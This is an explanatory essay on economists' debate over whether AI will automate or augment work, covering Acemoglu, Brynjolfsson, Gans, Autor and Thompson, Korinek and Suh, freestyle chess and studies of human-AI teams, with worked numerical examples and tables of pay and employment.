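Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics to show how designers can pursue the same goal in different ways. The United States had 161,000 such mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000.

The "Aviation Maintenance Automator" uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each step. The airline no longer has a reason to pay for a mechanic's training, so wages fall even if cheaper repairs lead it to hire more people. The "AMT Assistant" (AMT stands for aviation maintenance technician) helps a trained mechanic by analysing photographs and diagnostic data, suggesting tests, filling in the paperwork and generating practice cases. It lets mechanics tackle rarer faults, but it also helps novices reach expert level sooner and compete with their seniors. The third tool, "AMT Liftoff", trains aircraft mechanics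 to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that skill is growing and hardly anyone has it yet, so the tool leaves nobody worse off.

The tools are hypothetical, so they illustrate the categories but are not evidence for them. Acemoglu and his co-authors admit that a tool like Liftoff may be rare. Their real parallel for the first tool is ride-hailing apps, which made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets unnecessary. Many more people became drivers, and average earnings in the trade fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. These averages include newcomers, so they do not show how much established drivers lost.

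### Would markets automate too much?

Prices guide firms to good outcomes only if they reflect all the important costs, and Brynjolfsson argues that two are missing. When a worker loses a job, some of the harm falls on family and neighbours, and the employer does not pay for it. Firms also hesitate to train people who may take their new skills to a competitor, although by one estimate he cites, companies may have to spend nine dollars on things like training for every dollar spent on machine learning.

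Acemoglu and colleagues add an argument about *rents*, which are earnings above what a worker could get elsewhere. Suppose a skilled operator earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 in another job, while a machine does the same work for $25 an hour. If the firm installs the machine, it saves $5 an hour but the operator loses $10, so together they are $5 an hour worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo which found that firms aimed automation at tasks with high rents, and that this reduced workers' earnings. Managers facing hostile unions may also automate to depend less on union members.

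They also blame the companies that develop AI. The largest ones already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups tend to build what those companies will buy. The field's highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as machines that exceed all human capabilities. In his essay *Will AI Replace Workers?* (2026), Acemoglu added that technology leaders generally underestimate human skill.

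These arguments are more specific than the evidence for them. Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. The historical record also complicates the case for steering. Brynjolfsson writes that augmentation was far more important than automation for most of the past two centuries, during which median wages rose more than tenfold. Markets produced most of that growth, apparently without a strong bias towards replacing people. He answers that modern technologies are different, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

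Brynjolfsson also makes an argument that points to a different remedy. In the McKinsey interview *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, he called imitating humans a "terrible business strategy" and described a chief financial officer who wanted to measure the return on AI by counting the jobs each department had cut. If such managers are simply making a mistake, they need better advice, and their competitors have a reason to do better. The case for government action is stronger when automation is profitable for the firm but harms others, as in the examples of taxes and rents.

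### Gans on schooling and scarcity

In a 2026 reply to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans argued that their definition of pro-worker technology contains a paradox. Such a technology must give workers more ability and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because few people have it. A tool that spreads an ability widely tends to lower its price. Schools do the same. Mass education removed the advantage that people who could read and write had when literacy was rare, yet few people would conclude that schooling is bad for workers.

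Whether workers as a whole gain depends on how far pay for expert work falls. Suppose ten experts earn $100,000 each, forty assistants earn $40,000 each, and a tool enables all fifty to do the experts' work. If pay for that work settles at $60,000, the experts lose $400,000 in total and the assistants gain $800,000. If it settles at $50,000, the experts lose $500,000 and the assistants gain $400,000. Gans accepts that workers as a whole can lose in this way, and compares their loss with the profits an industry loses when competition breaks up a monopoly.

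Acemoglu and his co-authors had already conceded much of this. They label expertise-levelling tools "ambiguous" and say that a technology can be socially desirable without meeting their definition. So both sides expect newcomers to gain and established experts to lose. But the schooling comparison does expose a problem with the label, which amounts to less than full approval of a tool that does what schools do. New tasks avoid Gans's paradox only until enough people have learned them. Acemoglu and his co-authors accept that a later version of Liftoff might bring unwelcome competition for the first generation of spacecraft mechanics, but this does not worry them.

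Levelling is already affecting hiring decisions. Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that some companies had seen AI raise their weaker call-centre staff almost to the level of the best, and had concluded that they needed fewer of the best. He thought this was short-sighted, because the AI's answers drew on the best workers' knowledge.

Gans also argued that the paper had not identified a clear market failure. Economists could justify action on fossil fuels because the price left out the cost of pollution, and he asked what the price of AI leaves out. He acknowledged that the paper briefly addresses this question, but he could not connect its answer to its proposals. His criticism seems too harsh on the arguments about rents and taxes, which both identify a specific gap between what a firm pays and what the economy loses. It is fairer on the argument about the culture of AI research, which does not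 explain why firms would keep turning down profitable products. The paper also does not estimate how much excess automation these causes produce together.

Acemoglu and Gans argued about AI again in October 2026, when Gans answered seven questions that Acemoglu had posted on Twitter. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects them with Acemoglu's agreement. The first question was whether the danger comes from superintelligence or from "distorted intelligence", which is a different subject from the definition of pro-worker AI.

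### What governments could do

Brynjolfsson doubted that any official could say in advance which technologies augment people, so his proposals are broad. He would tax income from labour at the same rate as income from capital, or a lower one, support training, and replace the Turing test with benchmarks for things that people cannot do alone. He compared the tax change with a carbon tax, which encourages many kinds of clean energy without picking one.

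Acemoglu and colleagues list nine policies, some more targeted. They would start with health care and education, because governments already pay for much of both. Public insurance programmes cover about 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spend on health care, and taxpayers fund 92% of spending on schools. After Congress offered incentives and penalties in 2009, electronic health records spread from about 10% of US hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that a large buyer can speed up adoption of a technology, but not that it can choose the version that raises demand for nurses.

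Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, objected to the whole project of steering AI towards augmentation, arguing that whether a technology helps workers depends on how the economy responds to it. Fertiliser automates none of a farmer's tasks, yet it reduced the need for farm workers because demand for food is inelastic. Cash machines took over some of tellers' work but made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The iPhone was not designed to imitate a teller, but it later made branches less necessary. This last example is weaker, because a customer who deposits a cheque by phone is using software to do a teller's task.

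He sorts most of the nine policies into two groups. One group, made up of research grants, prizes and public purchasing, is meant to change the technology, and he thinks these policies fail because nobody can certify a tool as good for workers. The paper's own examples include a tool that shows the difficulty, an AI system that helps US Patent and Trademark Office examiners find earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. The office could use the time saved to examine applications more thoroughly or to employ fewer examiners. The government can make that choice because it is the employer, but it can't make it for a private firm that buys a similar tool.

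The second group changes incentives through equal taxes, antitrust enforcement, a voice for workers, property rights in workers' expertise, and looser occupational licensing. Tadepalli finds these coherent but thinks they are really policies for redistributing income. The tax proposal would do more than that, since taxes also affect which machines firms buy. Two of the other policies conflict, since property rights in expertise would keep it scarce, while looser licensing would let nurses do more of what doctors do. Gans questioned whether doctors would consider looser licensing pro-worker.

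### Power at the workplace

In *Work in and beyond the Second Machine Age* (2017), David Spencer, an economist at the University of Leeds, argued that Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2014 book neglected the unequal power between employers and workers. Employers choose most workplace technology, and they can use it to speed up or monitor work as well as to cut jobs. On this view, better skills and better engineering will not be enough as long as workers have little say over how employers use machines.

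*The Turing Trap* centres its argument on power, although it does not cite Spencer. The power it describes comes from having knowledge that an employer needs. But a worker who is hard to replace for this reason may still have no control over the pace of work or whether a camera monitors their desk.

Acemoglu and colleagues go further towards Spencer's position. They describe software that a call-centre company in Colombia used to watch staff in their own homes, which flagged people for eating at their desks. They also compare two apps that they suspect are technically similar. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks, while Amazon uses Amazon Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They call only the first potentially pro-worker, and attribute the difference to the intention behind each app. They say they cannot predict which model employers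 will prefer in the long run. If the same software can be used in either way, steering its design is not enough, and somebody also has to influence how employers use it. Their proposals on unions and safety rules address this only briefly.

Some writers on the left want more than Acemoglu proposes. Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), a review of his wider political argument, called for a fuller account of class and worker organisation. A month earlier, Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defended him against an attack in The Economist but described his proposals as "all too vague".

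### Brynjolfsson and McAfee in 2025 and 2026

Brynjolfsson still holds the view he set out in 2022. In *Centaurs, Canaries and J-Curves*, a Newsweek interview, Weldon (2025) reported Brynjolfsson's conclusion that the real economic gains lie in augmenting human tasks. Weldon described Brynjolfsson's analyses as free of any particular corporate agenda, though Brynjolfsson and McAfee are co-founders of Workhelix, a company that helps firms work out their return on AI.

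In *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, Brynjolfsson (2026) updated the argument to cover AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps on their own. He divided valuable work into asking the right question, carrying out the task and evaluating the result. AI is becoming very good at the second, often better and faster than any person, so he expects value to shift to the other two. Many workers would become "Chief Question Officers" who direct fleets of agents. The cooks' problem applies here too, because asking questions will pay well only if good questions are hard to think of. He again called the future a choice, and warned that a few firms or governments could use the same technology to centralise control.

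Acemoglu seems to think there is more time to choose. In his July essay, he predicted that AI would be able to fully take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years, and the February paper called AGI a distant goal. If Brynjolfsson is right about how capable agents already are, a policy that takes years to change what engineers build may come too late.

Brynjolfsson has been more measured about jobs than the word "trap" suggests. He told McKinsey that AI was destroying many jobs, especially for young people in the most exposed occupations, but also creating opportunities. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quoted him in August as seeing "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction".

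McAfee recently warned that people learn difficult knowledge work by helping an expert with the routine parts, and that companies lose this "apprenticeship ladder" if they automate too much of that routine work too quickly (Fore, 2026, *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire*). He added that companies that stop hiring young people lose their most enthusiastic users of AI. He presented both losses as reasons for managers to slow down in their companies' own interest, without waiting for a government to steer them.

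## The case that it matters which tasks are automated

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu want engineers to build fewer machines that copy people. Other economists think this is the wrong way to judge a machine, because one that copies one person's skill often makes another person more capable. They think the same machine can both automate and augment work, and that what matters is whose tasks it takes over.

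Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied directly to Brynjolfsson's essay in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). Their counterpart to the Turing Trap is a Turing Transformation, in which a machine takes over a scarce skill, many more people can then do the rest of the job, and workers as a whole earn more. They made a related argument the same year in *Science*, in *Do We Want Less Automation?*, and Gans later wrote the 2026 reply on pro-worker AI.

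### When a machine makes the diagnosis

Medicine is one of their examples. Diagnosis is perhaps the skill that most sets doctors apart, and medical schools select and train people for it. Nurses and paramedics may be just as good as doctors at daily care or at helping patients cope with stress. An AI system that diagnoses illness imitates a doctor, so it is the kind of machine Brynjolfsson warns about. But in 2021 the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with median pay above $200,000, and about 3 million for registered nurses. A machine that makes doctors' diagnostic skill less valuable could open better work to nurses.

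A numerical example illustrates their formal model. Suppose a clinic visit takes an hour of diagnosis and an hour of care, and patients pay $100 for it. Only doctors can diagnose, but doctors and nurses can both provide care. The clinic can hire one doctor and two nurses, who each have two hours to work and could earn $30 an hour elsewhere. Handing a patient from doctor to nurse wastes so much time that the clinic has the doctor do both parts. The doctor is scarce and can earn up to $100 for the two hours, while the nurses earn $60 each elsewhere.

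Now an AI system can diagnose for $25 a visit, so all three people can spend both hours on care. That would be enough for two visits each, but handovers between machine and person cut the number by 40%, to 1.2. Each visit leaves $75 after the clinic pays for the AI, so each person earns 1.2 × $75 = $90. That is $30 more for each nurse and $10 less for the doctor. Total pay rises from $220 to $270.

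Without the nurses, only the doctor would have been affected, and only for the worse. Agrawal and his co-authors call this case, which comes from an earlier model of Acemoglu's, the Turing Trap. Even the option of buying the system could lower the doctor's pay, because it gives the clinic an alternative in negotiations. The same machine can therefore produce either outcome, depending on how many people lack the automated skill but can do the rest of the job.

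The nurses' gain could easily disappear. The model assumes that patients will buy all 3.6 visits the clinic now handles, up from one, at the old price. If the extra visits push the price down to $75, each person is left with 1.2 × $50 = $60, and the nurses are back where they started. The doctor could still see patients alone, but would then earn $75 instead of $100. The nurses also gain nothing if the price stays at $100 and the AI company charges $50 a visit. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI may have enough market power to take the whole benefit.

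The winners may also work in a different occupation from the losers. When eBay introduced machine translation, its sellers' exports rose 17.5%, according to research that Agrawal and his co-authors cite. The software competes with translators but helps shopkeepers who speak only one language, so a study of translators' pay would miss the shopkeepers' gains.

Technologies that extend people's abilities can also widen inequality. Agrawal and his co-authors point to the personal computer, which descends from Engelbart's work on augmentation, and to the internet. Both did things that no person could do, and both helped educated, well-paid workers most. Computers also displaced many workers in the middle, such as bookkeepers. But the three economists concede that others call these technologies automation and that nobody can classify them with confidence. This uncertainty supports their doubts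 about the distinction but weakens their claim that augmentation raised inequality.

### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions and checked bank statements against a company's books. Inventory clerks examined stock, kept records of it and worked out prices. Computers later took over many routine tasks in both jobs, so a count of automatable tasks would have put them at similar risk. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compared what happened to them.

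| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks: real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Inventory clerks: number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

David Autor and Neil Thompson, both at MIT, attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for people. Computers took over the easier part of the accounting clerk's job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problems that need specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder part, such as pricing calculations, and left counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Far more people could do that work, and pay fell as more of them entered the job.

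Their model makes three main assumptions. Someone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. The tasks in a job can't be divided among workers, so whoever holds the job must be able to do every task that a machine does not. And machines take over skilled tasks from easiest to hardest. Every job also includes some simple tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and machines never take over.

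Suppose each worker and each skilled task has a score between 0 and 1, with workers spread evenly along the scale, and a worker can do any task that scores no higher than they do. If the hardest task in a job scores 0.6, only the top 40% of workers can hold the job. As machines take over tasks from 0 up towards 0.6, they help those workers produce more, and pay rises. With the weight that Autor and Thompson give to simple tasks in their simulation, machines do about 49% of the job when they reach 0.59 and 50% when they reach 0.60. That last step barely changes how much the machines do, but it removes the last task that required any skill. Anyone can then do the job, so pay falls at once to the level of unskilled work.

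This is the paper's most unsettling result for a skilled worker, because pay keeps rising until it collapses. The result depends on machines taking over tasks in order of difficulty, which AI may not do.

### Scoring expertise by vocabulary

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson used the words in a task's description to score how much expertise the task requires. Specialists use short technical terms for things they discuss often, such as "elasticity" in economics, and other people seldom come across these terms. Autor and Thompson therefore count a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary reading and appears mostly in one subject. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and fiction, so it is weaker evidence of expertise.

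The score comes from an index that educational researchers built from 60,000 samples of school and college reading:

Index = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

U is the word's frequency per million words, adjusted for how evenly it is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 on the index and "luminance" 30.5, so "color" is roughly a thousand times as common. Autor and Thompson subtracted the index from 100, so that a higher number means more expertise, and averaged it over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. They also corrected for plain words that are rare in books, such as "mop", using a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. They then rescaled the result so that the average occupation in 1980 scored 0 and one unit was one standard deviation. Electricians score 0.91 and proofreaders −0.41.

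The expertise score is a crude measure, but across all occupations it predicts pay. Among jobs with similarly educated workers, one extra unit of expertise was associated with about 15% higher pay in 1980 and 18% in 2018. But dental assistants score 2.11 and computer scientists 1.33, although computer scientists earned more than twice as much. Executives score too low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases about plans and efficiency.

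Autor and Thompson then compared the US government's task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. The wording of the same task differs between the two lists, so they used a language model to convert each description into numbers that represent its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computer systems. The analysis covered 303 occupations, with pay and employment data for 1980 and 2018.

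| Change in an occupation | Associated change in pay | Associated change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 units | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Economists would expect the second row from earlier models of automation, since more tasks mean more work for people. The first row is new. Expertise affects who can enter a job, so it pushes pay and employment in opposite directions. But expertise accounted for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that the rest of the analysis left unexplained, so the contrast between the two kinds of clerk is much starker than most.

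### Same share automated, opposite results

These estimates can show why the share of tasks automated is a poor guide to pay. Suppose two jobs have ten tasks each, and software takes over two in each.

In the first job, eight tasks are demanding and score 1, and two are very simple and score −3. The average is 0.2. If software does the two simple tasks, the average for the remaining tasks rises to 1. In the second job, eight tasks are fairly simple and score −1, and two are very demanding and score 3, for an average of −0.2. If software does the two demanding tasks, the average for the remaining tasks falls to −1.

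| | Job losing its simple tasks | Job losing its demanding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 20% | 20% |
| Change in average expertise | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Predicted pay | +8% | −19% |
| Predicted employment | −50% | +13% |

On its own, losing a fifth of the tasks lowers pay by 6 or 7% in both jobs. The rise in expertise more than offsets this in the first job, while the fall in expertise adds to the loss in the second. Someone who counted only tasks would have predicted the same small pay cut and 25% fall in employment for both. These percentages come from applying average relationships from 1980 to 2018 to invented jobs, so they are not a forecast.

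It is hard to say which column a worker should prefer. People who keep the first job do well, but half of the positions disappear. More people work in the second job, and those who were already there are paid less.

### How well the evidence holds up

A link between expertise and pay does not show that automation caused the change in pay. For a stronger test, Autor and Thompson used another language model to identify the routine tasks in each job in 1977, which made up about half of all tasks. Computers did remove mainly such tasks, since two-thirds of the tasks lost by 2018 were routine, compared with only a sixth of those added. Autor and Thompson then calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if every routine task disappeared. They predicted rising expertise in 173 occupations and falling expertise in 127. Relative pay rose in the first group and fell in the second, by about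 the same amount for each unit of predicted change.

This test separates helpful from harmful automation without looking at wages first, which *The Second Machine Age* could not do. The prediction uses only the list of tasks in 1977 and the fact that computers are good at routine work. A similar prediction for AI would require knowing which tasks AI will take over, which is much less clear.

The same test gives weaker support for the claim about employment. Across all the occupations, predicted changes in expertise had no clear relationship with job numbers. A strong relationship appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They also had to leave out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because the classifier marked all of their tasks as routine. These are probably the jobs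 that workers who fear automation most want to know about. The theory assumes that every job keeps some tasks for people, so it does not describe jobs that nearly disappear.

Customer demand may also explain part of what happened to accounting clerks. In the model, employment in a job that keeps its expert tasks stays constant and falls only relative to jobs that have just opened up. But the number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third. Inelastic demand could explain that, as it partly did in the cotton mills. The model assumes that demand is not inelastic, but Autor and Thompson accept inelastic demand as a plausible alternative explanation.

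It is also unclear how much individual clerks gained. Average pay in an occupation can rise because the same people earn more or because the lowest-paid people leave. Autor and Thompson think both happened, but their data are not precise enough to separate the two.

### Firms that do both

Automation can also lower the skill a job requires and later raise it. Amazon's inventory systems took over most of the thinking in warehouse work. Now the company is trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and warehouse jobs may become scarcer but more technical and better paid.

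*Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021), by Sebastian Raisch of the University of Geneva and Sebastian Krakowski of the Stockholm School of Economics, reviews *The Second Machine Age* and two later business books, including one by Davenport and Kirby. Raisch and Krakowski object more broadly that the books treat automation and augmentation as a choice managers make for each task. They define augmentation as people and machines working closely together on a task, which implies nothing about pay.

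In Raisch and Krakowski's account, augmentation and automation often lead to each other. At the fragrance company Symrise, an AI system searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between ingredients and the customers who liked them. For two years the company's master perfumers confirmed, rejected and refined what it found. The company then let the system generate new formulas by itself, which created more joint work before and after the automated step. The perfumers now enter each client's requirements, and later choose a formula and refine it with the machine, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. At the bank JP Morgan Chase, recruiters worked with an AI system for a year to find out what predicted good performance, and the bank then automated the assessment of candidates. Raisch and Krakowski expected the bank to need its recruiters' help again when it began looking for different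 skills.

They call this relationship a paradox and think firms that commit to one side do badly. Firms that only automate lose the people who know how to change the process, while firms that only augment have to pay for long experiments that often fail and keep their employees' biases.

These few company cases come largely from press reports, and none includes figures on pay. They show that firms switch between automation and augmentation, but not how often, or whether employees benefit. By Brynjolfsson's reasoning about bargaining power, the perfumers may have weakened their own position, since two years of their corrections gave Symrise a model containing some of what they knew. Raisch and Krakowski also expected the mixture to last because machines had no common sense and could do only the one task they were trained for. Today's general-purpose models can do many kinds of task, which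 weakens the second reason.

### What skilled workers should expect, and Brynjolfsson's reply

The expertise theory can give different answers for two people in the same office, whereas asking whether a machine imitates or extends people gives one answer for everyone who uses it. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, applied the theory to AI that writes computer code. For senior engineers, the tool takes over minor work such as looking up syntax and routine debugging, so their pay will probably rise as they spend more time on design. Writing working code was the main skill junior engineers had to offer, so the theory predicts lower starting pay for them, though possibly more jobs, as people with less technical training enter the field.

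They expect a similar split in health care. Doctors' pay may fall as AI learns to diagnose, while nurse practitioners, who have advanced training but are often not allowed to diagnose complex conditions themselves, could take on more work and earn more. This depends on licensing rules, which they expect doctors' organisations to defend.

AI may also automate different tasks than computers did. In most professions, the routine tasks that computers took over were supporting work such as filing and data entry, so the work left to professionals tended to become more expert. AI can pick up unwritten knowledge, including some of the judgement that makes experienced professionals scarce. A lawyer or doctor whose pay rose as office software spread therefore can't assume that AI will have the same effect.

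Brynjolfsson's side can fairly reply that a Turing Transformation works only while machines leave something for people to do. In the clinic, the nurses gained because the AI could diagnose but not provide care. If it could do both, they would gain nothing. So the overall balance between automated tasks and new tasks for people still matters, even if the effect on each worker depends on which tasks are automated.

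Autor and Thompson's estimates support this reply, since occupations that gained tasks had higher pay and more employment. In their 2026 essay they repeat Brynjolfsson's story about the ancient Greeks and call doing existing things faster and more cheaply a "comparatively minor achievement". Agrawal and his co-authors end by advising engineers to look for skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people use them, which is also a way of steering technology, but toward a different target.

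Research on new kinds of work adds to the case for steering. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, found that new work creates new areas of expertise, and that workers with this expertise earn a premium because it is scarce. They traced some new work to surges in demand at particular times and places. Building factories during the Second World War seems to have helped local workers move into better-paid and more expert jobs, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026). Government spending can therefore help to create new expertise, although the wartime building programme did not require anyone to judge which machines would be good for workers.

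Particular experts can end up worse off even when the overall balance is favourable. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers, and they doubt that radiologists whose skills AI overtakes will become AI researchers.

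## The case that augmentation is a passing stage

Steering machines towards augmentation, or towards the right tasks, helps workers only while there is still work for people to do. Some writers expect that work to run out. They argue that people complement machines only while machines can't do the whole job alone, and that engineers keep removing the need for human help. The programmer Haldar, in *You can't run with the machines*, called working alongside machines a "halfway house between humans doing something and it being fully automated". He doubted that Brynjolfsson and McAfee's list of human abilities would last any longer than Levy and Murnane's.

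### Leontief's horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would replace human labour as they had replaced horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), noted that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. The telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach in that period, but farms and growing cities still needed the animals. After cars and tractors with engines arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960. A forecast made in 1900 from the previous sixty years of growth would have been badly wrong.

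In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee called the usual reply to fears of mass unemployment incorrect. That reply, which they had used themselves in their 2014 book, is that people always want more, so there will always be work. But machines may satisfy the new wants too. Demand for transport, for example, kept growing throughout the twentieth century, but this did not preserve work for horses.

*Technological Progress Anxiety* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2015) compares workers to horses. Owners kept fewer horses once an extra animal's work was worth less than its feed and care. Workers would reach the same point if an hour's work no longer paid for food and rent, and the post raises the question of what would then happen to people who own no property.

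### Pay that rises before it falls

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain how machines could replace workers, which the horse story does not. They rank every small task in the economy by how much computation a machine needs to do it. Machines can do all the tasks below a certain level, which rises over time, and people must do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, like the chassis and the brakes of a car, so output depends on getting all of them done.

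If total factor productivity is set to 1, output is

Y = [K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is capital, L is labour, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital per unit of labour and σ is 0.2, so one task can hardly replace another. Their formulas give the following path.

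| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

At first, each newly automated task frees people to concentrate on the remaining tasks, which limit total output, and pay rises almost as fast as output. Once more than 83% of tasks are automated, the same people crowd into very few tasks, and pay falls by about 85% while output keeps growing. At 91%, each human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital, so human work is no longer the scarcer of the two. Being the only ones who can do the remaining 9% of tasks does not protect people's pay.

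This result is harsher than the phrase "a passing stage" suggests, because wages collapse well before machines can do everything. Pay rises fastest just before it starts to fall, so workers' experience so far is a bad guide to their future pay.

With twenty units of capital per worker instead of ten, labour would stay scarce for longer, until machines could do about 95% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, which they simulate in four scenarios. In the first, tasks have no upper limit of complexity and enough hard ones remain that wages rise forever. In the second and third, the human brain sets a limit, which machines reach in twenty years or in five, and wages collapse before they get there. In the fourth, AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains, and wages fall and then recover once investment catches up.

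Korinek and Suh's model depends heavily on two assumptions, one favorable to workers and one unfavorable. The first is that a machine and a worker are equally productive at any automated task, so pay can't fall below where it started. Horses had no such floor, and neither would people if machines kept getting cheaper. The second is that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. Writing prompts for an AI, for instance, consists of setting a goal, reading, judging and trying again. Acemoglu and Restrepo, by contrast, rely on new tasks to restore demand for workers. If Korinek and Suh are wrong about new jobs, the turn may never come.

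### Three reasons people might stay needed

Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not accept Leontief's conclusion, partly because there were still many tasks machines could not do. In 2015 no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant worker, and people had more common sense than machines and were better at setting goals. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee made this claim only for "at least the next decade", which has now passed. Korinek and Suh's example also shows that having tasks machines cannot do does not guarantee workers good pay.

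A second reason people may keep their jobs is accountability. A court or hospital may want a person to answer for a decision even when a machine could make it. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society may choose to keep human, such as that of judges, priests and lawmakers. In their model, with enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even after full automation becomes possible. But accountability can keep people in their jobs whether or not they still improve the decisions.

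Brynjolfsson and McAfee put most weight on people's wish for human company. People go to plays and matches to see what other people can do, regulars choose a bar partly for the welcome, and a good coach motivates in a way that a book can't. People still follow chess grandmasters who would lose to a program on a phone. But if most displaced workers moved into hospitality and coaching, their numbers would create the cooks' problem from the android story.

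The essay's other differences between people and horses concern income rather than work. People can own capital and vote. Alaska pays eligible residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund ($1,884 each in 2014), and Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagined a similar dividend from robots.

### Chess after 2005

Chess is a natural first test because it has already gone through the whole cycle. The 2005 freestyle tournament, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee used as their model of partnership, was the first of eight held up to 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, from the University at Buffalo, used a later chess program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances by the teams and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Teams held 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the program's preferred move. But the computers were already slightly ahead on the average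 size of their errors, so part of the teams' lead depends on the measure used.

According to *Cyborg evals*, a proposal for tracking the same contest in software, mixed teams were better than computers from 2005 to 2007, their advantage was in dispute from 2010 to 2017, and it was gone once AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, appeared in 2017. The post cites no match between AlphaZero and a mixed team, so the end date is less certain than the decline. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) points to one obstacle for the human partner. Members of a human team find out who is better at what by talking, but a neural network can't explain its moves.

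If those dates are about right, people and chess engines worked usefully together for somewhere between a few years and two decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Chess is an unusually clean case because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most professional work lacks.

### Is the pair better than its better half?

Researchers have since run the chess comparison on many other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well the person did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, and this gave them 370 comparisons. They expressed each result in standard deviations, so a score of 0.5 means the average moved by half the usual spread between results.

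The person and machine together did much better than the person alone, by 0.64. The researchers call this "human augmentation", a narrower use of the word than Brynjolfsson's, since it doesn't cover pay or doing new things. But together they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. An employer who cared only about the measured result would on average have got better results from using just the stronger of the two.

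For the passing-stage view, the average matters less than whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. One study in the collection used the same set-up for three tasks, and two of those tasks show this pattern.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
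| Identifying birds from pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. In the hotel-review task, people overruled the AI at the wrong moments. As AI improves, more tasks will come to resemble that one, and human involvement will go from improving the results to worsening them. This prediction is inferred from comparing different tasks at one time, and the researchers did not observe the change in any single task.

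The kind of task also mattered. Pairs did 0.27 worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better when people wrote or drew something, although with only 34 such results the gain could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that creative work mixes parts that suit people with routine parts that a machine can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, however, both partners made the whole decision and the person had the final say.

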